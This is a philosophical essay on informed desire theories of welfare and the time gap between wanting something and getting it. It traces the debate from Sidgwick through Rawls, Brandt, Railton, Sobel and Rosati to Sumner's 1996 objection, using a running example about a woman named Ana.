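# The time gap in informed desire theories of welfare: can getting what one wanted fail to benefit the person who wanted it?

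## What informed desire theories say, and where time enters

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers also call it well-being and distinguish it from other kinds of value a life can have. A woman who gives most of her income to charity may be living a morally admirable life, but whether that life is good for her is a separate question. On an informed desire theory, a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want if she knew the relevant facts.

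People usually want things before they get them, sometimes long before. By the time the thing arrives, the person may have died or stopped wanting it, or she may get it and find nothing good in it. L. W. Sumner argued in 1996 that this gap undermines desire theories of welfare. H. E. Baber replied in 2010 that simply getting what she wanted makes a person better off, other things being equal.

Most classifications, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, divide theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Desire theorists hold that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's desires. They can accept that friendship is good for nearly everyone, since nearly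 everyone wants it, but they will say that friends do no good for someone who has no interest in having them. The philosopher Chris Heathwood suggests in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that this may be at least as plausible as insisting that friends are good for such a person.

The view owes much of its standing to economists. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou in 1920 still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, and used desires, and the money people would pay, as an indirect measure of them. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and understood welfare in terms of desires alone. In 1977, John Harsanyi took a person's own wants and preferences to be the ultimate criterion of what is good for her. This approach was principled, but it was also convenient, because economists can infer preferences, but not pleasure, from choices.

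### Getting what one wants, and feeling satisfied

In the sense the theory requires, a desire is an attitude towards a state of affairs, such as wanting one's daughter to recover or a book to be finished. The desire is satisfied if that state of affairs comes about, even if the person doesn't know it has and feels nothing. This is different from felt satisfaction, the contentment people often feel when they get what they wanted.

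A person's desire can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied, and the reverse is also possible. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, uses the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's case of an exile who badly wants his children to live good lives but has no way of getting news of them. If they do live well, he has what he wanted but feels no satisfaction at it. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is blissfully content because he believes that his family, friends and colleagues love and respect him. In fact they hold him in contempt and only pretend to love and respect him, so his desire for their love is unsatisfied.

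### Actual desires and informed ones

In the simplest version of the theory, every desire counts. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the standard objection with a case from Thomas Carson. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted and the water will make him sick. Drinking would give him what he wants, but it would plainly be bad for him. Disregarding desires for mere means, such as wanting a ladder to reach a shelf, doesn't answer the objection, because the man may want to quench his thirst for its own sake.

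Many theorists conclude that only informed desires matter, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. If the man had known about the pollution, he would not have wanted the water, so the theory no longer implies that he benefits from getting it. The idea goes back to Henry Sidgwick, and its later defenders disagree about how much the person has to know. In one common version, she knows and vividly appreciates every fact except those about what is good or bad.

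Heathwood thinks the repair unnecessary. He compares two short stretches of the man's life, one in which he drinks and one in which he stays thirsty, both ending before any sickness sets in. The first contains everything in the second plus a drink he intensely wanted, and it is surely better. Drinking comes out worse only when the days of illness are added, and a theory that counts actual desires gives that result too, since illness frustrates many other desires. Whoever is right about the river, the distinction between a benefit other things equal and a benefit overall matters later. Calling something a benefit other things equal leaves aside its further effects on the person's welfare, good or bad. In that sense a drink of polluted water can be a benefit, even though the man would have been much better off without it.

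Perhaps I would want caviar if I fully appreciated what it tastes like to those who love it. As James Griffin pointed out, it doesn't follow that you do me a favour by giving me caviar now, when I can't stand it. On the reading of informed desire theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfying a desire can therefore benefit a person only if she actually has it. This reading agrees with the one that counts hypothetical desires about anyone who is already well informed and wants what she would want if informed.

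### How much a satisfied desire is worth

Most or all desire theorists accept that the stronger a desire is, the more its satisfaction benefits the person and the more its frustration harms her. The simplest way to make this exact is a sum, taken over everything the person wants for its own sake:

welfare = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Suppose someone's desire to finish a novel has a strength of 9 and her desire to live by the sea has a strength of 4, where the numbers show only relative strength. If she finishes the novel but never lives by the sea, the two desires together give her a net gain in welfare of 5 (9 − 4).

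Not everyone accepts the formula as it stands. Kagan argues that desire theories are more plausible as accounts of what makes a life go well than of what makes it go badly, which would remove the minus term. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it. He imagined a drug that causes a fierce craving every morning and is always available, and he doubted that promptly satisfying a long series of these cravings would make anyone better off. Theorists also agree less about duration than about strength. Some give extra weight to a desire held for twenty years, while others think the length of the wait makes no difference.

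Mariqueo-Russell observes that a rule of this kind also does not fix when to measure a desire's strength, and this is the important omission for the temporal gap. It makes no difference if the desire stays equally strong until its object comes about, but if the desire fades or grows in the meantime, anyone who applies the rule has to choose a time. Read without amendment, the basic formula uses the strength the desire had while the person had it, and the only further condition is that its object comes about at some time.

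### Two reasons for holding the theory

Desire theories appeal to people mainly because of the thought that a person's good cannot leave her indifferent. Peter Railton gave this thought its best-known wording in 1986, when he wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it could fail to engage that person in any way. Philosophers now call this idea the resonance constraint. It holds that nothing can be good for a person unless it engages her own favourable attitudes, though Railton allowed that these might be the attitudes she would have if she were rational and aware. Desire is a very clear case of a favourable attitude, so a theory built on desire seems well placed to meet the constraint, unlike a list of goods drawn up without regard to what anyone wants.

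Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, remarks that many philosophers think Railton's sentence is true, but that there is little consensus on what it means. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint. One is that a good must suit the person, and another is that she must not be estranged from it. Some writers mean that she must not be emotionally indifferent to it, and others that she has the authority to settle what is good for her. Philosophers also disagree about when a good must resonate with the person. Mariqueo-Russell follows Dale Dorsey in supposing that it must do so when she acquires it, but he grants that one could require only that it resonated with her at some point.

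Hedonists can accept the resonance constraint too, since people are hardly indifferent to pleasure. People usually move from hedonism to a desire theory because they reject what Griffin named the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can benefit a person unless it enters her experience. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble treats this requirement as the right motivation for hedonism and extends it to harm.

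Cases of undiscovered wrong count against the proverb. Suppose a man's wife has an affair, which he would hate, but he never finds out and nothing else he cares about changes. Or suppose a landlord watches his tenant through a hidden camera for years. He tells nobody and keeps no recordings, and she lives exactly as she would have if he had not watched her. On the experience requirement, neither the husband nor the tenant has lost anything. Many people find this hard to believe, and a desire theorist can explain why, because the husband wanted a faithful wife, the tenant wanted privacy, and neither got what they wanted. Robert Nozick's experience machine supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. The machine would undetectably give you the experience of writing a great novel, but you would not have written one, as you wanted to.

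Some desire theorists remain unconvinced by these cases and count only the satisfactions of which the person is aware. Heathwood, who has defended such a view, acknowledges its drawback, which is that the undiscovered affair then does the husband no harm.

Theorists who drop the experience requirement hold that a person can benefit from events far away. The exile benefits when his children live good lives, even though he will never hear from them again. On this view, a person can also benefit from events at a distant time, unless the theorist adds a condition that rules this out. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, addresses the many cases in which a person wants something at one time but it comes about only at another, when she does not want it.

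### Ana

Ana is well informed. At 20, she knows what judges do all day and what she would have to give up to become one. She wants to be a judge at 40, for its own sake and with a strength of 9, and at 40 she is one. If she has wanted this all along and is glad of it now, the case is uncontroversial.

Suppose, though, that she stopped caring at 30. She has nothing against being a judge. She just doesn't want it any more, and she ends up on the bench because her career was already heading there. Hers is a lapsed desire, one that its holder has lost by the time its object comes about. The basic formula still gives her 9. She had a desire of that strength and its object came about, and the formula contains no condition that the two must overlap. Had the post gone to someone else, it would have taken 9 away from a woman who had not wanted the job for ten years. (It matters that Ana is merely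 indifferent. If she had come to loathe the idea, her appointment would frustrate a present desire, and one would have to set that loss against the old gain.)

A theorist who measured a desire's strength at the moment the person gets what she wanted would reach a different answer, because by then the strength is zero. Heathwood (2005) also reached a different answer, by counting a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it while she is getting what she wanted. Both approaches add something to the basic formula.

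Suppose Ana wants a reform of the bail laws rather than a job. She works for it for most of her life and wants it, again with a strength of 9, until she dies. Parliament passes it two years later. The formula still yields 9 for this posthumous satisfaction, since it doesn't require her to be alive. One could add such a requirement, and Mark Overvold did something close to that in 1980 when he restricted the theory to desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a time only if the person exists at that time. This excludes Ana's desire, because the bail laws can change when she no longer exists.

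In the disappointment case, Ana is alive and still wants the post. She wants it at 30, at 39, and on the morning she takes the oath. Then she does the work and finds it empty. Sidgwick called such prizes "Dead Sea apples", which turn to dust and ashes in the eating. The formula again gives 9, because she wanted to be a judge and is one, and the sum does not include felt satisfaction. If she also wanted to enjoy her work, as most people do, that desire is unsatisfied and counts as a loss, which may well outweigh the gain from the first. But the post itself still counts as a gain, other things equal.

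On an informed desire theory, Ana gains only if she would have had the desire knowing the relevant facts, and knowing what judges do all day may not be the same as knowing what it will be like to be one. Sidgwick thought that a person who could forecast well enough what getting the apple would be like would not have wanted it.

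## Sidgwick to the mid-1990s: information as the remedy for disappointing desires

Sidgwick's Dead Sea apple comes from his discussion of Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that whatever a man desires is what he for his part calls good. A familiar problem with this is that people want things they know to be bad for them, and in *The Methods of Ethics* Sidgwick gives the example of champagne that is sure to disagree with the drinker. He doesn't think the example refutes Hobbes. As with the polluted river, the harm lies in the after-effects, which this drinker foresees but doesn't feel in advance, so Sidgwick sets them aside and considers only the thing desired. Even then, it may turn out to be dust and ashes or, more often, partly match what the person expected but still fall well short. Sidgwick concludes that what someone desires is only her "apparent good".

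The first edition of Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* came out in 1874 and the seventh in 1907, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004). Heathwood thinks the book may contain the first in-depth discussion of the desire theory, and he describes Sidgwick's solution to the problem of disappointing desires as the orthodox one today. Sidgwick built up the conditions for an informed desire in steps.

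Sidgwick first considered how strong a desire is. Prudent people curb their desires for things out of their reach, such as fine weather or great wealth, but think no less of those things. The relevant strength is therefore how much a person would want something if she judged that she could get it by her own action. He then added a condition to deal with desires that disappoint when satisfied. The person must have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it will be like to have the thing, so that she would foresee any disappointment.

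But a thing can be just as she imagined it and still be bad for her on the whole because of what it brings with it. Sidgwick therefore extended the forecast to all the consequences of every course open to her. He rejected the simpler test of asking her afterwards whether she regrets her choice, because some kinds of conduct change what people want. Among the worst effects of such conduct, he thought, is that it can make a man desire his lesser good more than his greater. Such a man may live until his death as a contented pig and regret nothing. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences and adequately realised them in imagination at the present time.

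That last step specifies when the judgment is made as well as what knowledge it draws on. The earlier self makes it, and the later self enters only as something the earlier one foresees. If Ana wants at 20 to be a judge at 40 but will stop caring at 30, her future indifference is one more fact for the 20-year-old to consider, and she decides how much it matters. Sidgwick also thought that a rational person has equal regard for all the moments of her conscious life, so he wanted the earlier self to judge from one time without favouring any.

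Sidgwick did not quite adopt the definition. He granted that it was intelligible and admissible, and that it explained a person's good entirely by facts, actual or hypothetical, about what she desires. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over other desires, and so carries a dictate of reason. Most later desire theorists kept the appeal to what a person would desire if she foresaw the consequences, but dropped the claim about a dictate of reason.

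### What Rawls, Brandt, Griffin and Railton added

John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passage that Heathwood quotes, a person's good depends on the plan she would choose after careful reflection, having reviewed "what it would be like to carry out these plans" in the light of all the relevant facts. This adds to Sidgwick's forecast a knowledge of how her aims fit together. A young woman might correctly foresee what it is like to be a judge and to be a concert pianist without noticing that both careers need the same fifteen years. Rawls also gave the person's later self a say, which Sidgwick had not done. He wanted her to be able to affirm her plan at each stage of carrying it out, so that she has no cause at one age to complain of what she did at another.

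Richard Brandt was more interested in how facts affect a person's desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Someone who has hated dogs since one bit him in childhood may know that most dogs are harmless. Brandt's test is whether he would still hate them after dwelling on that fact often enough. Brandt counts only the facts available at the time, so Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, does not consider his view quite a full-information account. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objected that this limit would make a person's good vary implausibly with the state of science in her day.

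Heathwood reports that James Griffin thought the objection to counting actual desires "overwhelming". Griffin also narrowed the knowledge required for a desire to be informed. In *Well-Being* (1986), an informed desire is one that a person forms by appreciating the nature of its object, so she needs only what lets her see the object for what it is. But his own caviar case shows that getting what she would want if informed may not benefit her as she is.

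*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a simpler example. A woman who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully informed counterpart already knows, so she has no desire to look it up. If the woman's good were whatever her counterpart wants for herself, looking up the time would not benefit the woman.

Peter Railton's answer, also from 1986, was to separate the person who has the information from the person who benefits. On his view, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she contemplated her present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser who also knows what the ordinary self is like, including her untrained palate and her ignorance of film times. This lets Railton handle the disappointment case, because an adviser who knows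 both what a judge's day is like and what Ana is like can tell that the work will be empty for her, even if many of her colleagues love it.

Heathwood points out that the adviser may not be kind. She may feel only disdain for her ordinary self, seeing how ignorant and uncultivated that self is, and wish it ill. Theorists can stipulate that she is benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for the person she advises, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

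### Desires that change on the way

In all four versions, the desires of an informed person at some moment settle what is good for her. Brandt had already seen that there might be no such moment to choose. Suppose a six-year-old boy decides he wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster. Hardly anyone would think that his family, or the man himself at fifty, has to honour this desire to make his life go well. Brandt argued that people's desires change all the time, so there is no single set of them to satisfy as far as possible. A theorist who wants to add up the satisfactions in a life must first say which of the boy's and the man's desires count. Brandt found no plausible way to do this, and he preferred to understand welfare as happiness.

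In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Richard Hare drew the distinction needed to address this problem. He separated now-for-then preferences, which are about what I now want to happen at some later time, from then-for-then preferences, which are about what I will want at that later time to happen then. The two usually agree. Hare held that when they don't, prudence is concerned with then-for-then preferences, together with what I now want for now.

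In a variation on Ana's case, which career is better for her depends on whether her past desires count. At 20 she wants, with a strength of 9, to be a judge at 40. By 40 she no longer cares about that and wants, with a strength of 6, to be teaching instead. She can't do both. If her desires count regardless of when she had them, being a judge gives her a net gain of 3 (9 − 6) and teaching a net loss of 3 (6 − 9). If only her desires at 40 count towards the value of what happens at 40, being a judge is a loss of 6 and teaching a gain of 6.

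Hare thought that information could bring the two kinds of preference closer together. On his view, if I fully represent to myself what I will want in some future situation, and how strongly, I acquire an equally strong preference now for getting it then. So a fully informed Ana would want at 20, with a strength of 6, to be teaching at 40. But she could still want, with a strength of 9, to be a judge. Information alone would therefore leave her with two conflicting preferences. Hare's principle of prudence resolves the conflict by leaving out her now-for-then preference to be a judge.

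Derek Parfit pressed the point about past desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it, and that he now has no wish to write poems. Most people would say that the old desire gives him no reason to write them. But a theorist who thinks that welfare is the satisfaction of desires, and that timing within a life makes no difference, will find it hard to explain why. Such a theorist already lets a person's future desires count now.

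Parfit's example includes its condition because some desires depend on their own persistence. A man who wants to swim when the moon comes up probably wants to do so only if he still feels like it at moonrise, and nobody thinks he has missed out if by then he would rather stay dry. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that such a desire, once lapsed, is cancelled and so neither satisfied nor frustrated, much as a bet is off when the match never takes place. Shaw thinks a conventional account of desire can handle such cases once philosophers distinguish getting the desired thing from more psychological notions of satisfaction. On either account, if Ana wanted to be a judge only as long as she went on wanting it, her appointment at 40 should not give her the 9 that the basic formula assigns. The difficulty remains if her desire, like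 that of Parfit's young poet, had no such condition.

The problem gets worse when the choice itself shapes the desires. Suppose Ana could become a judge or a musician, and would prefer whichever life she led. If her preferences decide which life is better for her, then each is better than the other if she leads it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues that principles of this kind lead to incoherence, and that a life's value for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it. On this view, how Ana would regard a judge's life if she were a musician is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her. This fits badly with Sidgwick's definition, in which a person judges both careers before having either.

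### Knowing how one will respond

Ana can know a judge's hours and pay, the kinds of case that come up, how most judges feel about their work, and how she herself will feel about it on an ordinary day in her third year. Only the last of these reliably protects her from a Dead Sea apple, because work that satisfies everyone else may still disappoint her. Sidgwick's "emotional" forecast surely includes this knowledge, and so does Rawls's review of what carrying out a plan would be like. A theorist who left it out would require less information but would have no remedy for the disappointing desires that prompted the requirement.

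Suppose, then, that at 20 Ana knows she will find the work empty. If this makes her stop wanting it, her desire was never an informed one, so the theory doesn't count it and her later disappointment is no objection. But she may still want it. A man can want to finish the boat his father left half built, knowing that he will dislike every hour of the work and feel little when it floats. Sidgwick noticed that people also sometimes give in to a desire while aware that satisfying it will be less rewarding than the desire makes it seem. If the man finishes the boat and finds nothing good in having done so, he has got what he wanted without any false expectation that better information could have corrected.

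One could reply that nobody who *really* took in how little he would get out of something would still want it. This reply is risky for a desire theorist. If it is a claim about psychology, it is probably false, since people do their duty, keep promises and pursue great works even when this makes them less content. If it is part of what the theorist means by "really taking it in", then the person's later response has become the test of what is good for her, and her desire only reflects that response. The theory would then come close to saying that a thing is good for someone if she will find it good when she has it. That may be true, but the desire theory's appeal, as Loeb also says, lay in the link between a person's good and her own motivation.

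### One judge for many lives

In the mid-1990s critics asked whether anyone could have this much knowledge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, his argument is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

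Together, the claims make trouble for any adviser who tries out the possible lives one after another. Someone who has spent forty years as a surgeon in a large city cannot find out what it is like to grow old in a village without having known anything else, because she would still remember the city. The adviser therefore has to forget each life before she starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help. The adviser ends up with a single outlook, formed by everything she remembers, and it may be so unlike the outlook she had within a given life that she misjudges that life. The process might also drive her mad. And having known perfection, she might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as someone might recoil from the thought of living with severe brain damage.

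Sobel's remaining objection is that a person's way of evaluating things changes as she ages, so full information yields a different adviser for every moment of her life. Ana's adviser at 20 and her adviser at 40 may disagree about the bench. Requiring full information was supposed to settle which desires count, but it leaves the theorist with several competing sets of them. Picking one adviser looks arbitrary. Combining their advice requires a rule for trading one off against another, and it would take a substantial argument to show that they all agree in the end.

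The LessWrong essay is mainly about whether an AI could use a similar procedure to work out what a person values. To deal with the disagreement, it suggests modeling versions of the person extrapolated from different starting times and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. The essay acknowledges that the members would have to be selected carefully. For a lapsed desire, the result depends on that selection, so whether Ana should be a judge at 40 will depend on how many seats go to her younger selves. The essay offers the parliament as a way of finding out roughly what someone values, and concedes that it may not be an adequate account of what that person's good consists in.

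Rosati made two arguments against the adviser, both of which Norlin (1995) explains clearly in a review. The first questions the adviser's authority and argues that the theory fails the resonance constraint, which it was designed to meet. The adviser needs empathy to understand what it is like for friends to hear their faults pointed out. The person she advises may lack that empathy, and would then have no obvious reason to be moved by what the adviser wants for her. It would be like telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

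Rosati's second argument is that the idea of the adviser is incoherent. A bird's-eye view of the options is easy to imagine with ice cream, because tasting a flavour doesn't turn anyone into a different sort of person. It is harder to imagine when the options are a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness, because each life cultivates some sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to change so thoroughly from one to the other that no personality would remain to prefer either.

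Norlin was only half persuaded. He thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also noticed that her arguments don't affect every informed desire theory. They might not apply if "full information" meant everything that a particular person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis, defended the stronger view against Rosati by treating a person's ideals about what to be like as part of that person's own motivation. *Against Utilitarianism*, another LessWrong essay, objects to Sobel's assumption that the judge of a life must never err, on the grounds that no ethical system could meet that standard. It also reports Anton Tupa's argument that one can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person who leads it.

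The more modest view is probably enough for the disappointment case. Ana needs to know only that this life will be empty for her, not how it ranks against every other life she could have led. People do learn things of this kind, imperfectly, by spending a month in the job or by noticing how they reacted to something like it. But a smaller version of Rosati's worry still applies within a single life. Between 20 and 40 Ana will acquire tastes, friends and a degree of tiredness that she can't yet imagine. To foresee the bench as she will experience it at 40, she needs some of the sensibility she will have by then. The more of it she has, the less clear it is that the resulting desire is the one she has at 20, but without enough of it her forecast is little more than a statement that she will be bored, which a twenty-year-old can easily ignore.

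### Going back to actual desires

Others thought the move away from actual desires was a mistake. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) defended the view that a person's actual desires are the ones that count. He observed that defenders of desire theories seemed by then to agree that only hypothetical desires should count. According to an abstract of the article, he rejected two reasons for this move. The first is that desires based on false beliefs are irrelevant to welfare, and the second concerns desires that a person lacks only because she doesn't know enough. Against the first, he argued that a desire doesn't become irrelevant merely because a false belief caused it, and that the simple theory has a principled way to deal with such desires.

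A blog post, *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010), makes a similar case using the example of someone who wants to harm a man called Joe but would stop wanting to if he learned more. A desire like this is ordinarily conditional. He wants to harm Joe if, say, Joe wronged him. If Joe did not, then harming Joe doesn't give him what he wanted, and we can see this without appealing to a fully informed counterpart. It would be odd for him to want to harm Joe whatever Joe had done. But if he did, the fact that new information would remove his desire would be merely a fact about causes, and would no more discredit the desire than the fact that a blow to the head would remove it.

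Most Dead Sea apples can be handled in this way. If Ana wanted to be a judge provided that the work was absorbing, she hasn't got what she wanted. The theorist reaches this result by describing her desire more carefully, without adding to her knowledge. Only a person who wanted the post whether or not the work was absorbing has had her desire satisfied. Mariqueo-Russell, in a dissertation that uses "Dead Sea apples" as the name for a whole class of objections, likewise argues that they don't require anyone to give up the appeal to actual desires. Baber later took a position on whether satisfying such an unconditional desire benefits the person.

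Theorists who still appeal to informed desires have to justify doing so, and David Enoch argued in 2005 that they have no good justification. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be right and there would be nothing to improve. Desire theorists hold that desires make things good for people, so by the same reasoning they should accept desires as they are, unless they implicitly believe in a good that desires are meant to track.

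In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defended the rationale for an idea he had earlier called unworkable, since a procedure can have a good rationale even if no one could carry it out. He argues that information gives a person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, in which case the marriage she wants isn't available. He compares the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, which they can do without any view about which flavour ought to win. He adds that idealisers who wanted to rig the outcome would hardly have chosen a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

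This seems a good reply to Enoch, and it explains why false expectations matter without appealing to a good that is independent of desire. But the ice cream test works well partly because it has no time gap. The taster forms her preference with the flavour in her mouth, and she can have a bowl of it a minute later, while she still likes it. Someone can understand accurately what something would be like and still not want it by the time it comes.

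Suppose someone tells Ana at 20, truthfully and vividly, that she will lose interest in the law at 30. She may give up her ambition to be a judge. She may realise that she only ever wanted to be one for as long as she cared about it. Or she may say that she still wants to be on the bench at 40, and that she hopes her older self will do the job well even if she has gone off it. If she says this, her desire is fully informed, but it will be gone by the time it is fulfilled. Sidgwick's contented pig is a reminder that the later indifference may not be an improvement. Whether Ana grows wiser in her twenties or just becomes lazy, the forecast doesn't make her want at 40 what she wanted at 20.

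Ana's wish to see the bail laws reformed is an even harder case for the information remedy. She may know exactly what the reform will contain, whom it will help, and that Parliament will pass it two years after her death. Sumner's 1996 objection starts from the time gap between a desire and its fulfilment, which remains even when she has made no mistake.

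## 1996: Sumner's objection

Informed desire theories had many eminent supporters when Sumner (1996) rejected them in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*. In *Sumner on Welfare*, a critical notice of the book, Sobel (1998) counts John Stuart Mill, Brandt, Hare, Griffin, Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton among the philosophers who had been sympathetic to such a theory. He leaves out Sidgwick because he accepts Robert Shaver's criticism of those who include Sidgwick.

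Sumner, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, shared one of the desire theorists' main convictions, that welfare is subjective. This means roughly that how well a life goes for someone depends on her own attitudes. In Sobel's outline of the book, Sumner argues for this view in the first three chapters before turning to hedonism and, in chapter 5, to theories based on preference. But he thought desire was the wrong attitude to defer to, because people want a thing before they have it, and sometimes only before.

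### The argument

Later philosophers report the objection in slightly different ways. Sobel takes it to be that informed preferences fail to connect what people expect with what they experience. Meyer (2011), in a review of *Time and Identity*, the collection that contains Baber's reply, lists the three cases that Baber answers, which are lapsed desires, posthumous satisfaction and deep disappointment. One can assemble the argument from these reports in five steps:

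1. Desires look forward. A person wants a thing before she has it.
2. Since she doesn't have it yet, her desire rests on an expectation of what having it will be like.
3. The thing she wanted can come about and leave her, by her own lights, no better off.
4. If something leaves a person no better off by her own lights, it has not benefited her.
5. So the satisfaction of a desire is not sufficient for a benefit.

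Sumner supports step 4 by arguing that welfare is subjective. Many desire theorists would grant this step because it is close to the resonance constraint.

Not all desires are about the future. A woman in a hot bath may want to be exactly where she is, and a man who has just posted a letter may want to have put the right stamp on it. Bykvist (2002), in *Sumner On Desires and Well-Being*, thinks that Sumner's concept of desire is unusually narrow. But Sumner doesn't need the premise that all desires are about the future. Many desires do come before their objects, and step 5 is established if even one of them brings no benefit when its object arrives.

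The link between desire and expectation is also looser than step 2 suggests. The man who finishes his father's boat expects no reward from it. Ana expects the bail reform to help other people but has no expectation of what it will be like for her, since she will be dead.

The phrase "by her own lights" causes more trouble because it doesn't specify a time. Becoming a judge is good by Ana's lights on the morning she takes the oath, but no longer is by the following spring. Sumner needs the later verdict to be the one that counts. If the earlier verdict was a guess, the later one is better informed, since by spring she knows the job. But that reason disappears if she already knew at 20 everything she would learn on the bench. Against an informed desire theorist, Sumner has to say that the later verdict counts because she reaches it while living the life she is judging. That may well be right,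 but it is a claim about time, and the premise about expectation doesn't support it.

### Time and expectation

Sumner's cases therefore raise two different objections. The first is that Ana may be disappointed by the post because she was wrong about what it would be like. The second is that what she wanted may come too late, after she has stopped wanting the post or, in the case of her reform, if she dies before Parliament passes it. This can happen even if her expectations were accurate.

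An example in Dorsey's *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2011) isolates the objection about time. In 2010, someone wants to climb Mount Everest during 2012. In 2011 he loses this desire and develops an aversion to the climb, and in 2012 other people force him to make it. If the old desire had a strength of 9 and his present desire to stay off the mountain has a strength of 5, the basic formula gives him a net gain of 4 (9 − 5) from a climb he now dreads, leaving aside how much he minds the coercion. He need not have been wrong about the cold, the thin air or the view. He may even have known in 2010 that he would lose the desire the next year, and have wanted to climb anyway.

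If the climber wanted to climb Everest only if he still felt like it, he is like the man who wanted to swim at moonrise, and he has not got what he wanted. Sumner's objection works only if the desire has no such condition. According to the University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, a summary of a talk, Baber thinks that satisfying an unconditional desire adds to a person's welfare even if she no longer has the desire. The speaker aimed to show that desire theorists must deny this.

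Sumner's case about death is less effective. Ana is neither disappointed by the bail reform nor indifferent to it, because by then she has no attitudes at all. Concluding that the reform does her no good requires a further premise, such as the experience requirement. Sumner accepts that requirement, but many desire theorists had already rejected it because of cases like the undiscovered affair. They have no reason to treat posthumous satisfaction as a counterexample unless they already find posthumous benefit absurd. Lapsed desires raise a difficulty even without the experience requirement. The climber is alive and knows exactly where he is, yet it still seems odd to say that the climb is in one way good for him.

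Full information leaves the objection about time as it was. Whether it removes the objection about expectation depends on what the information includes.

### A dilemma about information

Ana can still find the work empty if her information leaves out how she will respond to being a judge. Brandt's version of the theory allows this omission. As Murphy notes, it requires only knowledge of established facts, and when Ana was 20, no science had established how she would feel about being a judge at 40.

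A theorist can avoid this by including her later response in the information. This doesn't make the theory circular, because "you will find it empty" is a prediction about her psychology. *Dead Sea Apples and Desire-Fulfillment Welfare Theories* (Lauinger 2011) criticises theories in which the person is fully and vividly informed about everything *non-evaluative*. Such theories can include this prediction, but not the claim that being a judge would be bad for her, because they are supposed to explain what it is for something to be bad for her.

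Sobel answers Sumner by pointing out that philosophers had long said a person must truly appreciate what she prefers before her preference counts as informed. If she does appreciate it, her expectation already matches her later experience, so the failure Sumner complained of has already been corrected. Lauinger considers replies on behalf of both actual and informed desires and finds them all inadequate. *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment* gives a more optimistic assessment, arguing that in many of these cases the person wanted several things together and got only some of them.

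Once the information includes her later response, the desire may no longer contribute anything to her welfare. We can test this by keeping the response fixed and varying the desire. Suppose Ana and her friend Beth both foresee, correctly and vividly, that they would find a judge's work equally dull. Knowing this, Ana still wants to be a judge for its own sake with a strength of 8, and Beth wants it with a strength of 1. Both are appointed, and both find the work just as dull as they foresaw. If the theorist holds that they benefit equally, or not at all, then the desire makes no difference and the response alone determines the benefit. If he holds that Ana gains 8 and Beth gains 1, then the desire does make a difference, but Ana gains a good deal from work that she doesn't enjoy.

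I think a desire theorist should accept the second result.

Ana knows how she will feel, and she weighs this along with the cases she could decide well and the kind of life she wants to have led. Her desire reflects how much each of these matters to her. Beth has the same facts but weighs them differently. A desire theorist thinks that this weighing is up to the person whose life it is. Ana is also neither deceived nor disappointed, since she expected dull work and got it. Deception probably explains much of the feeling that a Dead Sea apple does nobody any good.

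This answer works best when the later response is a feeling, such as boredom. But Ana might also foresee at 20 that she will weigh the same facts differently at 40, and will then conclude that nothing about being a judge, including the cases she decides well, was worth having. The two judgments conflict even though she overlooked no fact about the job at 20, so no further information will settle which one counts. When the person is fully informed, then, what remains of the objection about expectation is the objection about time.

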